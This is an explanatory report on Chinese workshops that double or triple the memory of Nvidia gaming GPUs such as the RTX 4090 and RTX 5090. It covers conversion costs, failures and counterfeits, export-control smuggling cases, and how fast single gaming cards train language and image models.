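VIK-on, a Russian technician, demonstrated the conversion on an MSI RTX 4090. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese sellers offer a kit with a two-sided board and a blower cooler. The board comes with most of the small components, and the buyer supplies the GPU die and the memory. Harper, in *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*, called the job high-risk and contrasted it with VIK-on's earlier modification of an RTX 3070. That modification kept the original board and doubled the memory by replacing the 1 GB chips with 2 GB ones.

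### Modified firmware

Along with new memory chips, the card needs different firmware, the small stored program that starts the card and sets up its memory. An RTX 4090's original firmware is written for 24 GB, so the card would not use any memory beyond that. The firmware also checks at startup that it matches an identity number in the die, according to Tom's Hardware. This check is an obstacle to simply copying the firmware from Nvidia's own 48 GB card.

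Workshops instead use modified firmware based on leaked Nvidia material. The Russian YouTube channel My Computer attributed the leak to hackers who obtained internal tools from Nvidia, while VIK-on speculated that Nvidia might have leaked the files itself.

The technique began as a way to repair cards. When one memory channel failed, technicians found they could switch it off and keep using the others, which produced cards such as an RTX 3090 with 20 GB of memory instead of 24 GB. Modders later worked out how to increase the capacity.

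Early 48 GB cards needed a special driver, but later ones do not, according to Uniko's Hardware, a Chinese-language site that has followed the boards closely. My Computer's card ran on Nvidia's ordinary GeForce driver. A company that uses such cards in a datacenter is therefore bound by the same licence clause as one that uses retail cards.

### Inside a 48 GB card

The channel My Computer got its card from XON, a Russian workstation and server shop, and linked the card to Peladin, a Chinese maker of small computers and graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* reports that the channel found memory on both sides of the card, sturdy power circuits, and good thermal pads between the rear chips and a metal backplate.

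In a half-hour graphics test, the die ran at about 2.7 gigahertz and 70°C, and the memory reached 86°C. The clock speed was above Nvidia's rated 2.52 gigahertz, so the smaller cooler did not slow the card down, though the test was much shorter than a training run, which might last weeks. The fan exceeded 5,000 revolutions per minute and reached 65 decibels, which the tester compared to an airplane.

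Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA’s “Modded” GeForce RTX 4090 With 48 GB VRAM Finally Gets Tested* that the channel also ran Gemma 2, a Google language model with 27 billion weights, without trouble. In a 16-bit format the weights alone take 54 GB, so the tester must have used a compressed version or kept part of the model in the computer's main memory. At 8 bits they take 27 GB, which would fit on this card but not on a normal RTX 4090.

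Observers disagree about where the board design came from. Tom's Hardware thought that it strongly resembled RTX 30 series boards, but said it was hard to be certain. The RTX 3090's board has places for 24 memory chips, 12 on each side, which would make it a convenient starting point. The AD102 die could fit on such a board because it has the same pin layout as its predecessor, GA102, and many boards can take either one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU*.

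Uniko's Hardware instead argues from the power circuits that the design derives from server-style versions of the RTX 4090. A graphics board converts its 12-volt supply into several lower voltages, each with its own circuit, or rail. The RTX 3090 has a rail called MSVDD that the RTX 4090 lacks, and the RTX 4090 has a 1.2-volt rail that the RTX 3090 lacks. The site found that the 48 GB boards looked more like those in blower RTX 4090s built for computer manufacturers. It concluded that the designers had drawn on those boards and on the two-sided RTX 6000 Ada. The designers also had to adapt the power circuits, because the converted card has a power target of 450 watts, compared with about 300 for the RTX 6000 Ada.

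The electrical argument is more convincing than a general resemblance, though a single explanation may not apply to every card. Uniko's Hardware counted about three power layouts in teardown videos, two of them very similar, and took the differences to be successive revisions. On either account, someone designed a new board and put it into production, so the supply of converted cards does not depend on scrapping old RTX 3090s.

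### From the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 5090

Modders had enlarged the memory of older cards more simply. The RTX 2080 Ti has eleven 1 GB memory chips, and replacing them with 2 GB chips gives 22 GB. T0@st, in *22 GB Modded GeForce RTX 2080 Ti Cards Listed on Ebay*, described a California seller's $499 listing for such cards, aimed at people who run language and image models. Unmodified cards were $300 to $400. One commenter had bought a modified card for a relative in China and wrote that it worked well for AI at the price.

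The RTX 3080's board has unused places for memory chips. Fengpo, a Chinese manufacturer, filled them to raise the card's memory from 10 GB to 20 GB, as Club386's *Chinese brand Fengpo launches RTX 3080 20GB card* reports. Fengpo also fitted the card with an RTX 4090 cooler, a part that conversion factories have left over.

In August 2024, two modified RTX 40 cards appeared at AutoDL, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. A customer posted log files showing an RTX 4090 D with 48 GB of memory and an RTX 4080 Super with 32 GB. The logs are good evidence that the cards worked in a commercial service, but they do not show how they were built. Notebookcheck inferred that the boards had memory on both sides.

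By 2026, plain RTX 4080s with 32 GB of memory were on sale second-hand in China for about $1,480. TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM* attributes the extra memory to higher-capacity chips, but GDDR6X chips hold at most 2 GB each. The card's 256 data lines normally serve eight 2 GB chips, so the modified cards more likely use sixteen in a clamshell arrangement.

Evidence for larger memories on RTX 50 cards is weaker. A Chinese technician said 32 GB RTX 5080s were already common in China, but Maruccia treated the claim as unconfirmed in *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*. In September 2026, the manufacturer Shenzhen Suqiao Intelligent Technology advertised a 96 GB RTX 5090 on Alibaba for $3,888, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*.

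A 96 GB RTX 5090 is plausible. The standard card has 16 memory chips of 2 GB each, but GDDR7 also comes in 3 GB chips, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA could release RTX 5090 SUPER with 64GB GDDR7* explains. Mounting chips on both sides of the board would allow 32 of the 3 GB chips, for a total of 96 GB. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same die and has that much memory.

The price is harder to believe. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported that the cheapest US listings for an ordinary RTX 5090 were above $5,000 that month. Suqiao would have to obtain the die for far less than that and still pay for a board and 32 new memory chips. Gerke also questioned the price and specifications in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*.

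A 128 GB version is even more doubtful. HotHardware's *A GeForce RTX 5090 Modded With 128GB VRAM Commands An Eye-Watering Price* traced the claim to a social media account that described prototype memory and a price of $13,200. It was unclear how anyone had built the card or where it was on sale.

| Card | Original memory | Modified memory | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 22 GB | On sale; one buyer's report that it worked |
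| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 20 GB | Product launched by a named manufacturer |
| RTX 4080 Super | 16 GB | 32 GB | Logs from a cloud service |
| RTX 4090 D | 24 GB | 48 GB | Logs from a cloud service |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | Teardown and tests |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | A technician's claim |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 96 GB | An advertisement |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 128 GB | A rumour |

### What a conversion costs

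Tom's Hardware gives about $142 for the RTX 4090 kit and $24 for each memory chip. The original card supplies 12 of the 24 chips, so the workshop has to buy 12 more:

$142 + (12 × $24) = $430

If a workshop bought the RTX 4090 at its launch price of $1,599, it would spend $2,029 before shipping, labour, equipment and the cost of failed attempts. Tom's Hardware put the usual Chinese price of a finished 48 GB card at about $3,320, which would leave $1,291 to cover those costs and any profit.

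However, few workshops can have paid the launch price, because an unmodified RTX 4090 already sold for more than $2,700 in China in November 2023. At that price, the same conversion would leave the workshop less than $200 before labour. The table shows the most a workshop could pay for the original card and still cover the cost of parts.

| Reported price of a 48 GB card | Where the price comes from | Left after $430 in parts |
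|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | RTX 4090 D in China, 2024 | $2,070 |
| $2,800 | Gamers Nexus film, 2025 | $2,370 |
| $3,320 | Typical price in China | $2,890 |
| $3,400 | Water-cooled version in China | $2,970 |
| $4,400 | Russian retailer | $3,970 |

The $3,400 figure is from TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400*. The $2,800 figure is second-hand, from AngleOff66's forum thread *Gamers Nexus 3 hour investigative video on GPUs*. In that thread, an electronics repairer argued that conversion could not pay for itself without a shop's other income. Another participant replied that sellers had found the market large enough to justify a custom board. The kits and the many listings support the second view, at least for workshops that can get dies cheaply. A shop that salvages the die from a dead card avoids most of the expense, and VIK-on avoided the $288 memory cost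 by taking chips from defective cards.

### What conversion leaves unchanged

A converted RTX 4090 keeps its original die, so its arithmetic rate, TPP and performance density stay the same, as does its nominal memory bandwidth. The conversion therefore changes none of the quantities in the US limits, although it can double the size of the model that fits on the card. The intended market is the only part of the export test that might change, since a seller may now advertise the card for servers.

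Conversion does not improve the links between cards. A converted RTX 4090 still has only its PCIe connection, because a new board can move the connector but cannot add link circuits that the die does not have.

Extra memory chips also don't improve error correction, which stores check bits alongside the data so that the card can detect and repair accidentally flipped bits. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025) lists Nvidia's 48 GB Ada workstation card as having error-correcting GDDR6. The converted card has GDDR6X, which is faster but runs hotter. The published results from My Computer's tests cover heat, noise and speed, but not memory errors.

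Nvidia does not support any of these conversions. TweakTown warns that buyers get no factory warranty and cannot know who did the soldering or whether the memory will stay within its specifications. A datacenter with hundreds of cards can keep spares, but a buyer with one card bears the whole loss if it fails.

### Failures and counterfeits

A 48 GB RTX 4090 sent to Northwest Repair shows how a poor conversion can fail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation*, a flimsy bracket held the rear memory's cooling in place, and the board had cheap power components. A transistor in the circuit that steps 12 volts down to the memory's much lower voltage had failed and let the full 12 volts through, which destroyed several memory chips and damaged the die.

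The shop's technician called 48 GB cards unreliable, but his example is weak evidence because the owner had already tried to repair the card by feeding 21 volts into the board. My Computer's card, by contrast, had well-made power circuits and proper cooling for the rear chips. Quality evidently varies between workshops, and neither case gives a failure rate.

The trade in parts also supplies material for fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* describes a buyer whose card had an intact cooler but no die or memory underneath. The technician who opened it said his shop sees such cards all the time. Conversion factories are one likely source, since they remove these parts and sell the stripped boards.

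Other sellers fill the empty places on the stripped gaming cards. Northwest Repair found an RTX 4090 with an RTX 3080 Ti die, which fits because the two dies share a pin layout. The counterfeiter had polished off the original markings and printed new ones, leaving the position of one small resistor as the only visible difference between the dies. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* describes a similar card. Someone had shaved its die and memory chips and engraved false markings with a laser, and no test computer recognised it.

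These fakes fail as soon as someone plugs them in, but an online buyer cannot test a card before paying, so a listing is weak evidence that a working card exists. Some counterfeiters put in far less effort. Nasir (2026), in *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, reported on a card whose die was a piece of plastic with a production date of 2030.

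## Who bought the cards, how many, and for what use

There is no public count of the gaming cards in Chinese servers or of those that workshops have converted. The published figures range from sums in US indictments to guesses based on a leaked video, and most of the precise ones are for datacenter accelerators.

Some converted cards may have entered China legally. Exporters could ship the RTX 4090 there freely until November 2023. After that, some gaming cards could still enter the country lawfully, and owners could resell cards they already had. Smuggled cards may also go to gamers rather than be converted.

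The table grades the main claims about gaming cards by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies bought thousands of RTX 4090s before the 2023 rule | Press report | Gives only an order of magnitude |
| A factory was converting RTX 4090s in 2023 | One visitor's account, with photographs | No output figure |
| Repair shops in Asia add memory to export-controlled cards | On-site reporting | Covers only the shops visited |
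| Colorful was still making the RTX 5090 D V2 in June 2026 | Company statement | The company has a commercial interest |
| Factories convert RTX 5090s in bulk | Leaked footage | Number and speed of the lines unknown |
| Factories convert thousands of cards a day | A news outlet's estimate from that footage | Depends on unstated assumptions |
| Nvidia has stopped supplying GB202 dies for gaming cards | Rumour | Nvidia has not announced it |
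| A California company's owner smuggled over $300 million of servers | Indictment | Untested in court, and the share of gaming cards is unclear |

### Buying before the 2023 rule

The reports from late 2023 establish that Chinese companies were buying RTX 4090s in bulk, but contain little information about how many. The photographs of pallets from several brands suggest that the factory had wholesale suppliers, since cards bought from individual gamers would have arrived a few at a time. The photographs do not show how many such factories there were or how long the supply lasted.

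Prices also suggest that demand was high. An RTX 4090 cost more than $2,700 in China that November, about 1.7 times its US launch price. AI companies were one source of demand, but gamers and resellers also had reason to buy before the rule took effect, and the price does not show how much of the demand came from each group.

### The Gamers Nexus investigation

The hardware outlet Gamers Nexus did the most extensive on-site reporting, and released its investigation as a video on 17 August 2025 and as text that December. Its team travelled through Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Zhengzhou, Huizhou and Taipei and recorded more than 12 hours of interviews. It spoke to middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers, to users of the chips and to independent repairers.

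The team saw repair shops that salvage chips and add memory, as well as a pile of GPUs that had since come under export control. A professor it met insisted that the GPUs had been "legally obtained". That is plausible for hardware bought before the rules tightened, so finding a controlled chip in Asia does not prove that somebody smuggled it.

The outlet's account of a smuggler who worked in the western United States is second-hand, since one of its viewers met the smuggler, not its staff. The outlet spoke directly to a buyer in the United States who acquired graphics cards and supplied the GPUs to Chinese companies, in breach of US law. These accounts are good evidence that such dealers exist, but a handful of interviews can't establish how large the trade is.

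Gamers Nexus estimated the black market in AI chips at billions of dollars a year. The estimate covers both gaming cards and datacenter accelerators, which cost many times more, so even if the figure is accurate, it can't be used to work out how many gaming cards were bought.

According to the investigation, much of this activity is visible because the trade is an ordinary market in China, although the US government regards it as a black market. Several people quoted the same Chinese idiom about keeping one eye open and one closed. A repair shop that works on a controlled card is doing ordinary business, so it has little reason to hide from a visitor with a camera.

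### The RTX 5090 conversion lines

In October 2026, the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC shared footage of workshops converting RTX 5090s. *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes dozens of cards on the workbenches, from makers including Asus, Gigabyte and PNY. They included Founders Editions, which Nvidia designs itself, and expensive models from Asus's ROG Astral line.

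The mixture of brands suggests that the workshops were taking whatever RTX 5090s they could get. A company with a regular supply from one manufacturer would have less reason to dismantle premium models, whose elaborate coolers raise the price but are not used in the converted card. The supply also included Founders Editions, which are Nvidia's own cards.

The widely repeated figure of thousands of cards a day is less well supported. Tom's Hardware estimated it from the leaked footage, as Fox and Lion note in their summary of the article. Nobody has published production records or a count by the factories.

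A video can show how many cards are on the benches at one moment, but the daily output also depends on how long each card stays there:

Cards per day = cards in progress × working hours per day ÷ hours per card

If a workshop worked on 60 cards at a time, around the clock, and took three hours to dismantle, rebuild and test each one, it would finish 480 cards a day. To reach 2,000, it would need about four such lines or would have to cut the time per card to about 43 minutes. Either might be possible, especially if machines did the soldering, but footage of dozens of cards is not enough to show that a workshop produces thousands a day.

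At $5,000 a card, about the lowest US price in September 2026, buying 2,000 RTX 5090s a day would cost $10 million, or $3.65 billion over a year. RTX 5090 conversions alone would then be on the same scale as the whole black market that Gamers Nexus described in 2025. It seems more likely that factories worked through a large stock in a burst than that they kept up this pace all year, so multiplying the daily rate by 365 would give a poor estimate of annual output.

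### Prices and supply in 2026

US prices for the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999, passed $5,000 in mid-September 2026, and TweakTown pointed to bulk sales for AI servers as a cause. By 24 October, according to Fox and Lion, models from Nvidia's partners started at $8,500, about 70% more, and had almost disappeared from US shops.

These are US prices, and buyers do not need an export licence to use the card within the United States. An export ban alone would raise prices in China and, if anything, leave more cards for American customers. The US price rise means that demand there had outgrown supply, whether because AI users and exporters were buying more or because Nvidia was supplying fewer cards.

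On 10 October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* described a rumour that Nvidia would make no more RTX 5090s, including the D versions for China, and that a 24 GB RTX 5080 would become its top gaming card. The rumour came from an unidentified factory's notice, quoted by a leaker called hongxing2020. A second leaker, Zed Wang, supported the report and added that Nvidia would reserve the GB202 die for professional and datacenter cards. Tom's Hardware stressed that the claim was unverified and that Nvidia had not announced any such change.

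Nvidia would have a clear commercial reason for such a change, because it would probably earn more by putting its limited supply of GB202 dies in professional cards. The RTX Pro 5500 workstation card uses the same die as the RTX 5090 and lists at nine times the RTX 5090's launch price. Colorful said in June that it was still making the RTX 5090 D V2, but this does not contradict the rumour, which came four months later.

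If the rumour is true, the fastest gaming card Nvidia still makes would also fall outside the US export rule. Nvidia rates the 16 GB RTX 5080 at 1,801 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, which gives a TPP of 3,602. A 24 GB version with similar arithmetic speed would be well below the limit of 4,800. Factories could continue to convert existing RTX 5090s, but the supply would eventually run out.

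Chinese companies have another source of the same chip, the GB202, in professional cards designed to comply with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered three million of these cards, the RTX Pro 5500, each of which uses one GB202 chip. Even if the estimate of thousands of conversions a day is right, workshops converting 2,000 gaming cards a day would need more than four years to match that order. On these figures, the professional cards could supply far more computing power than converted gaming cards.

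The order was reportedly worth $35 billion, or about $11,700 a card. An RTX 5090 at the October price is cheaper and has a higher TPP, but it costs nearly twice as much per gigabyte of memory ($266 compared with $139). A large company that can order the professional card directly therefore has little reason to depend on converted cards for models that need a lot of memory. Smaller buyers, who cannot place orders of that size, are more likely customers for the workshops.

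### Smuggling prosecutions

The clearest legal link between gaming cards and smuggling is a California case. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the goods as export-controlled servers containing US-made GPUs. According to Connor, the case names the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

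*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted Lui on 29 September for conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The alleged exports by Lui's company, EarthMade Computer, took place in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say EarthMade received more than $176 million from two foreign companies between January and October 2024. Each conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison and the smuggling charge up to 10. No court has yet tested the charges.

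RTX 5090s were probably not among the goods, because Nvidia did not start selling the card until January 2025, after the period the charges cover. Prosecutors may have named it as an example of a controlled product, or in connection with later events.

The prices suggest that at least some of the servers contained datacenter accelerators. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. Eight RTX 4090s cost about $12,800 at their launch price, so a server with eight of them would have cost a small fraction of $281,000.

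At $281,000 a server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or some 8,500 accelerators if each server had eight. The same amount would buy about 188,000 RTX 4090s at the launch price. Estimating the number of gaming cards from the $300 million would require knowing what was in the servers.

Most other prosecutions involve datacenter hardware. In the largest, the Department of Justice announced charges in March 2026 against three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a US maker of AI servers, for conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. One of the three is a co-founder of the company. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts the servers' value at about $2.5 billion, more than eight times the sum in the Lui case.

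One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

| Case | Alleged scale | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro associates | About $2.5 billion | AI servers with Nvidia chips |
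| EarthMade Computer | More than $300 million | GPU servers; the case names the RTX 4090 and 5090 |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Includes a chip designed specifically for AI |
| Florida case | 400 chips exported | A100; authorities stopped further H100 and H200 shipments |
| Taiwanese case | 74 servers | B300, a newer datacenter accelerator |

The ALX Solutions case began with two arrests in California in August 2025. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* alleges exports from October 2022 to July 2025, including at least 21 shipments. The Florida figures also come from the Department of Justice. The Taiwanese figure is less certain because it comes from EconoTimes, which dates Sun's plea agreement to 12 November, a month after Reuters reported the guilty plea.

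Court cases probably understate the role of gaming cards. Investigators have more reason to pursue a shipment of servers worth millions than a parcel of graphics cards, and many of the gaming cards in China arrived lawfully. A shop that sells an RTX 5090 to a customer in the United States is not exporting it. It can ask the customer to sign a promise not to export the card, but it cannot track the card through later sales.

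Demand for banned hardware persisted despite the risk of prosecution. In June 2026, Mujtaba reported that black-market prices in China for some of Nvidia's Blackwell products had doubled, to as much as $1.1 million. A product at that price must be a complete datacenter system, since even an expensive gaming card costs less than a hundredth as much.

The US government has since tightened the rules again. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced on 16 November that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Two weeks later, Nvidia said it would appoint a compliance officer who would report to its chief executive and board.

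### Users and uses

Rental clouds such as AutoDL are among the best-documented users of converted cards. A rental company can divide one server among many customers, so it can use cards that no single customer would want to buy in bulk. The AutoDL logs do not show how many converted cards the company owned.

Universities also use the cards. Gamers Nexus interviewed academics as well as traders, and mentions economics professors who were building datacenters. Academic buyers often have small budgets and want to run experiments on their own machines, so cheap cards suit them. These examples do not show how common this is, or how many of the academics used gaming cards rather than older datacenter accelerators.

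Some court documents also identify buyers, but again mostly of datacenter hardware. In the Lui case, an FBI official quoted by the Department of Justice alleged that the Chinese government had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology. In a separate case over Nvidia GPUs, the department alleges that employees of a Chinese AI company took part in the conspiracy. Neither allegation identifies the final recipients of gaming cards.

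Sellers in Russia and California have also offered cards with enlarged memory, so demand is not limited to China. Buyers outside China choose these cards mainly for their price and memory, since most can legally buy datacenter accelerators. There is no public breakdown of how many cards belong to cloud companies, universities, financial trading firms or small AI developers, in China or elsewhere.

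No one knows how much of the cards' time goes to training and how much to running finished models. It is hard to tell from the conversion, because both uses benefit from server cooling and more memory. One rental customer may train a small model on a card, and another may run a chatbot on it later the same day.

Buyers probably use the cards mainly for inference, because the cards are relatively good at running models but lack the fast links between cards that large training runs need. This is a guess based on the hardware, and it applies less to small models, which a single card can train.

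## How fast one gaming card trains a model

A gaming card's training speed can mean its peak rate, its achieved rate or the work it does per dollar, and a card can do well on one measure and badly on another. The peak rate is the number of operations per second on the specification sheet. The achieved rate is what a real training run gets out of the card. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the peak that a run turns into useful work, connects the two:

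Achieved rate = peak rate × MFU

Operations per dollar = achieved rate × 3,600 ÷ price per hour

An RTX 4090 has a peak of 165.2 TFLOP/s in BF16, so at 50% model FLOPs utilization (MFU) it achieves about 83 TFLOP/s. It loses the rest mainly to waiting for data and to small operations that the Tensor Cores cannot speed up.

### Half speed with 32-bit sums

Nvidia's gaming cards multiply 16-bit numbers at half speed when they keep the running total in 32 bits, as training usually requires. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) found that some networks trained in FP16 matched the accuracy of their 32-bit versions only when the chip kept 32-bit totals. A developer could try 16-bit totals on a network that tolerates them, but Nvidia lists no faster mode for BF16, the more common training format today.

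*Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) measured the halving on an RTX 3070 Ti and listed it as one of two main differences from the A100. As with the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000, the die does not determine the limit. The RTX 3090 Ti and the A40, a server card, both use Nvidia's GA102 die with 84 streaming multiprocessors. Nvidia lists the A40 as slightly slower than the 3090 Ti in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 37.4 TFLOP/s compared with 40, but faster in BF16, at 149.7 TFLOP/s compared with 80. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit on the RTX 5090 as artificial.

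Comparisons based on advertised figures can be badly wrong. NVIDIA's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 trillion operations per second, a sparse 4-bit figure more than three times the H100's dense BF16 rate. When both use dense BF16, the H100 is 4.7 times as fast.

The MFU also depends on which peak is used. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the RTX 3090's peak as 142 TFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's dense figure for 16-bit totals. With 32-bit totals, the peak is 71.2 TFLOP/s. The paper's best result on the card, 35 TFLOP/s, is an MFU of 25% using the first peak and 49% using the second.

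### How much memory training needs

To run a model in a 16-bit format, a card stores two bytes for each parameter, or weight. Training takes about eight times as much. Most developers use an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. A common mixed-precision setup stores the following:

| Stored for each parameter | Format | Bytes |
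|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | BF16 | 2 |
| Gradient, the latest correction to the weight | BF16 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's average of recent gradients | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's average of their squares | FP32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

The master copy is there because a single correction is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Yuan and colleagues give a minimum of 12 bytes because they don't use a master copy.

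At 16 bytes per parameter, 24 GB holds the training state of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The RTX 5090's 32 GB is enough for 2 billion parameters, a converted RTX 4090's 48 GB for 3 billion, and an H100's 80 GB for 5 billion. The practical limits are lower because the card also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until it has used them to calculate the gradients. Processing more text in each pass (a larger batch) increases the memory that activations need.

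### Trading time for memory

Software can fit much larger models on a card by storing less or by storing it elsewhere, usually at some cost in speed.

One method is to discard activations and recompute them when needed. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about four. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the total from six to eight, or a third more arithmetic. Recomputing only part of it is often enough. *Asuka-FM* (González, Olmos et al., 2026) recomputed one type of layer in an image model, which reduced peak activation memory by about 30% and raised the total from six operations to seven.

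Another method is offloading, which moves data to the computer's main memory. This memory is cheap and plentiful, but the data has to travel over PCIe. A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of BF16 weights. Moving them to the card takes 0.54 seconds at 26 GB per second, the practical speed Yuan and colleagues give for PCIe Gen 4. The card needs the weights for both the forward and the backward pass, so the transfers take about 1.1 seconds in total.

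With double buffering, the card can keep computing during that time, working on one layer while the next arrives in a second area of memory. An RTX 4090 that trains a 7B model at 2,700 tokens per second gets through about 2,900 tokens in 1.1 seconds, so a batch larger than that can hide the transfers almost completely. When Yuan and colleagues removed double buffering on a GH200, a datacenter chip with a much faster link to main memory, training speed fell by 31%. The loss would probably be greater over a gaming card's PCIe connection.

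Developers can also store the optimizer's numbers in fewer bits. This adds little time, but rounding can erase small corrections. Stochastic rounding reduces this risk by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the errors average out. Storing weights, gradients and both of Adam's averages in BF16 takes 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, combined all these methods in a training program for gaming cards. They describe how each one raised the limit on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 GB of memory:

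- The basic program could train a 0.5B model but ran out of memory at 1.5B.
- With recomputation and 16-bit optimizer averages, the 1.5B model fitted, but only two text sequences at a time. Offloading the averages raised that to 12.
- A 3B model also required offloading the master weights, which allowed eight sequences. Splitting the largest calculations into chunks and offloading stored activations raised the number to 24.
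- Once the batches were that large, the card could offload gradients as well without losing much time, and a 7B model fitted.

By then the graphics card held only about two of the model's layers at a time, and the computer's main memory had become the constraint. The 7B model needed about 54 GB of main memory, close to the limit of a high-end gaming PC.

### Language models on one card

Schultheis and Alistarh then measured training speed on the RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 4090. Each weight update used about 500,000 tokens. They report the fastest combination of settings for each model size. In the FP8 runs, the program used 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications and BF16 for the rest.

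| Model size | RTX 5060 Ti, FP8 | RTX 4090, FP8 | RTX 4090, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16,500 tokens/s (70% MFU) | 47,000 tokens/s (58%) | 39,000 tokens/s (73%) |
| 1.5B | 5,700 (67%) | 20,000 (69%) | 14,000 (81%) |
| 3B | 3,100 (69%) | 10,600 (68%) | 7,000 (80%) |
| 7B | 1,400 (70%) | 4,300 (61%) | 2,700 (71%) |
| 14B | – | 2,000 (55%) | 1,300 (59%) |

The 61% for the 7B model can be checked from the operation counts. Each token takes 39.2 billion operations in FP8 and 3.9 billion in BF16. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 4090's peak rates are 330.3 and 165.2 TFLOP/s:

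39.2 billion ÷ 330.3 trillion per second = 118.7 microseconds

3.9 billion ÷ 165.2 trillion per second = 23.6 microseconds

At its peak, the card would therefore take 142.3 microseconds per token, or about 7,030 tokens per second. The measured rate of 4,300 is 61% of that. If the calculation used the 660.6 TFLOP/s that Nvidia's older paper gives for FP8, the same run would have an MFU of only 36%.

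The official peak speeds are approximate. In a test of a single large multiplication, Schultheis and Alistarh got about 103% of the rated speed from the RTX 4090 and up to 108% from the RTX 5060 Ti, so the MFUs in the table are slightly too high. The L40S, a server card, reached only about three quarters of its rated speed in the same test, apparently because it slowed down to limit heat or power.

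For large models, these speeds do not depend much on using LLMQ. Llama-Factory, an existing training program, trained the 7B model on the RTX 4090 at 2,500 tokens per second, compared with 2,700 for LLMQ in BF16. LLMQ's advantage was larger with small models. It could also use FP8, which made the 7B model 59% faster to train.

Yuan and colleagues used an older gaming card, the RTX 3090, and kept nearly everything in main memory. Their program sends the weights to the card one layer at a time and returns each layer's gradients as soon as the card has calculated them. The CPU runs the Adam optimizer, which involves little arithmetic but a lot of data that would otherwise have to cross the PCIe link. The test machine had 251 GB of main memory and an older PCIe Gen 3 connection, and each text sequence was 8,192 tokens long.

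The RTX 3090 trained a 7B model at 768 tokens per second and a 14B model at 341. The 14B run reached about 30 TFLOP/s, a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 42% based on the card's 71.2 TFLOP/s peak. ZeRO-3, an established offloading program, was about a fifth slower on the 7B model and ran out of memory on the 14B model.

Yuan and colleagues report that the 14B model used 104 GB of main memory, but by their own minimum of 12 bytes per parameter, it should have needed 168 GB. Either the program stored some of the numbers in fewer bits or the measurement missed part of the total. The speeds in these runs are consistent with the operation counts.

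### An image model on one card

González and colleagues used a single RTX 4090 to train a model that generates images from text. The model has 206 million parameters, so memory was much less of a problem than for the language models. The run took 161 hours, including image preparation, and would have cost $53 with the card rented at $0.33 an hour.

The resulting model scored 0.609 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their descriptions. Two larger models, SDXL (2.6 billion parameters) and FLUX.1 (12 billion), scored 0.406 and 0.660. The smaller model often fails to draw text several words long correctly. González and colleagues also used other people's finished models to read the descriptions and compress the images, so the $53 does not cover the whole system.

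Reported utilization averaged 75.6% including recomputed operations, or 64.8% without them. Preparing the images in advance was important for reaching this level. When the card had to compress larger images during training, compression took 62% of the time, and utilization was between 14.5% and 26.2%.

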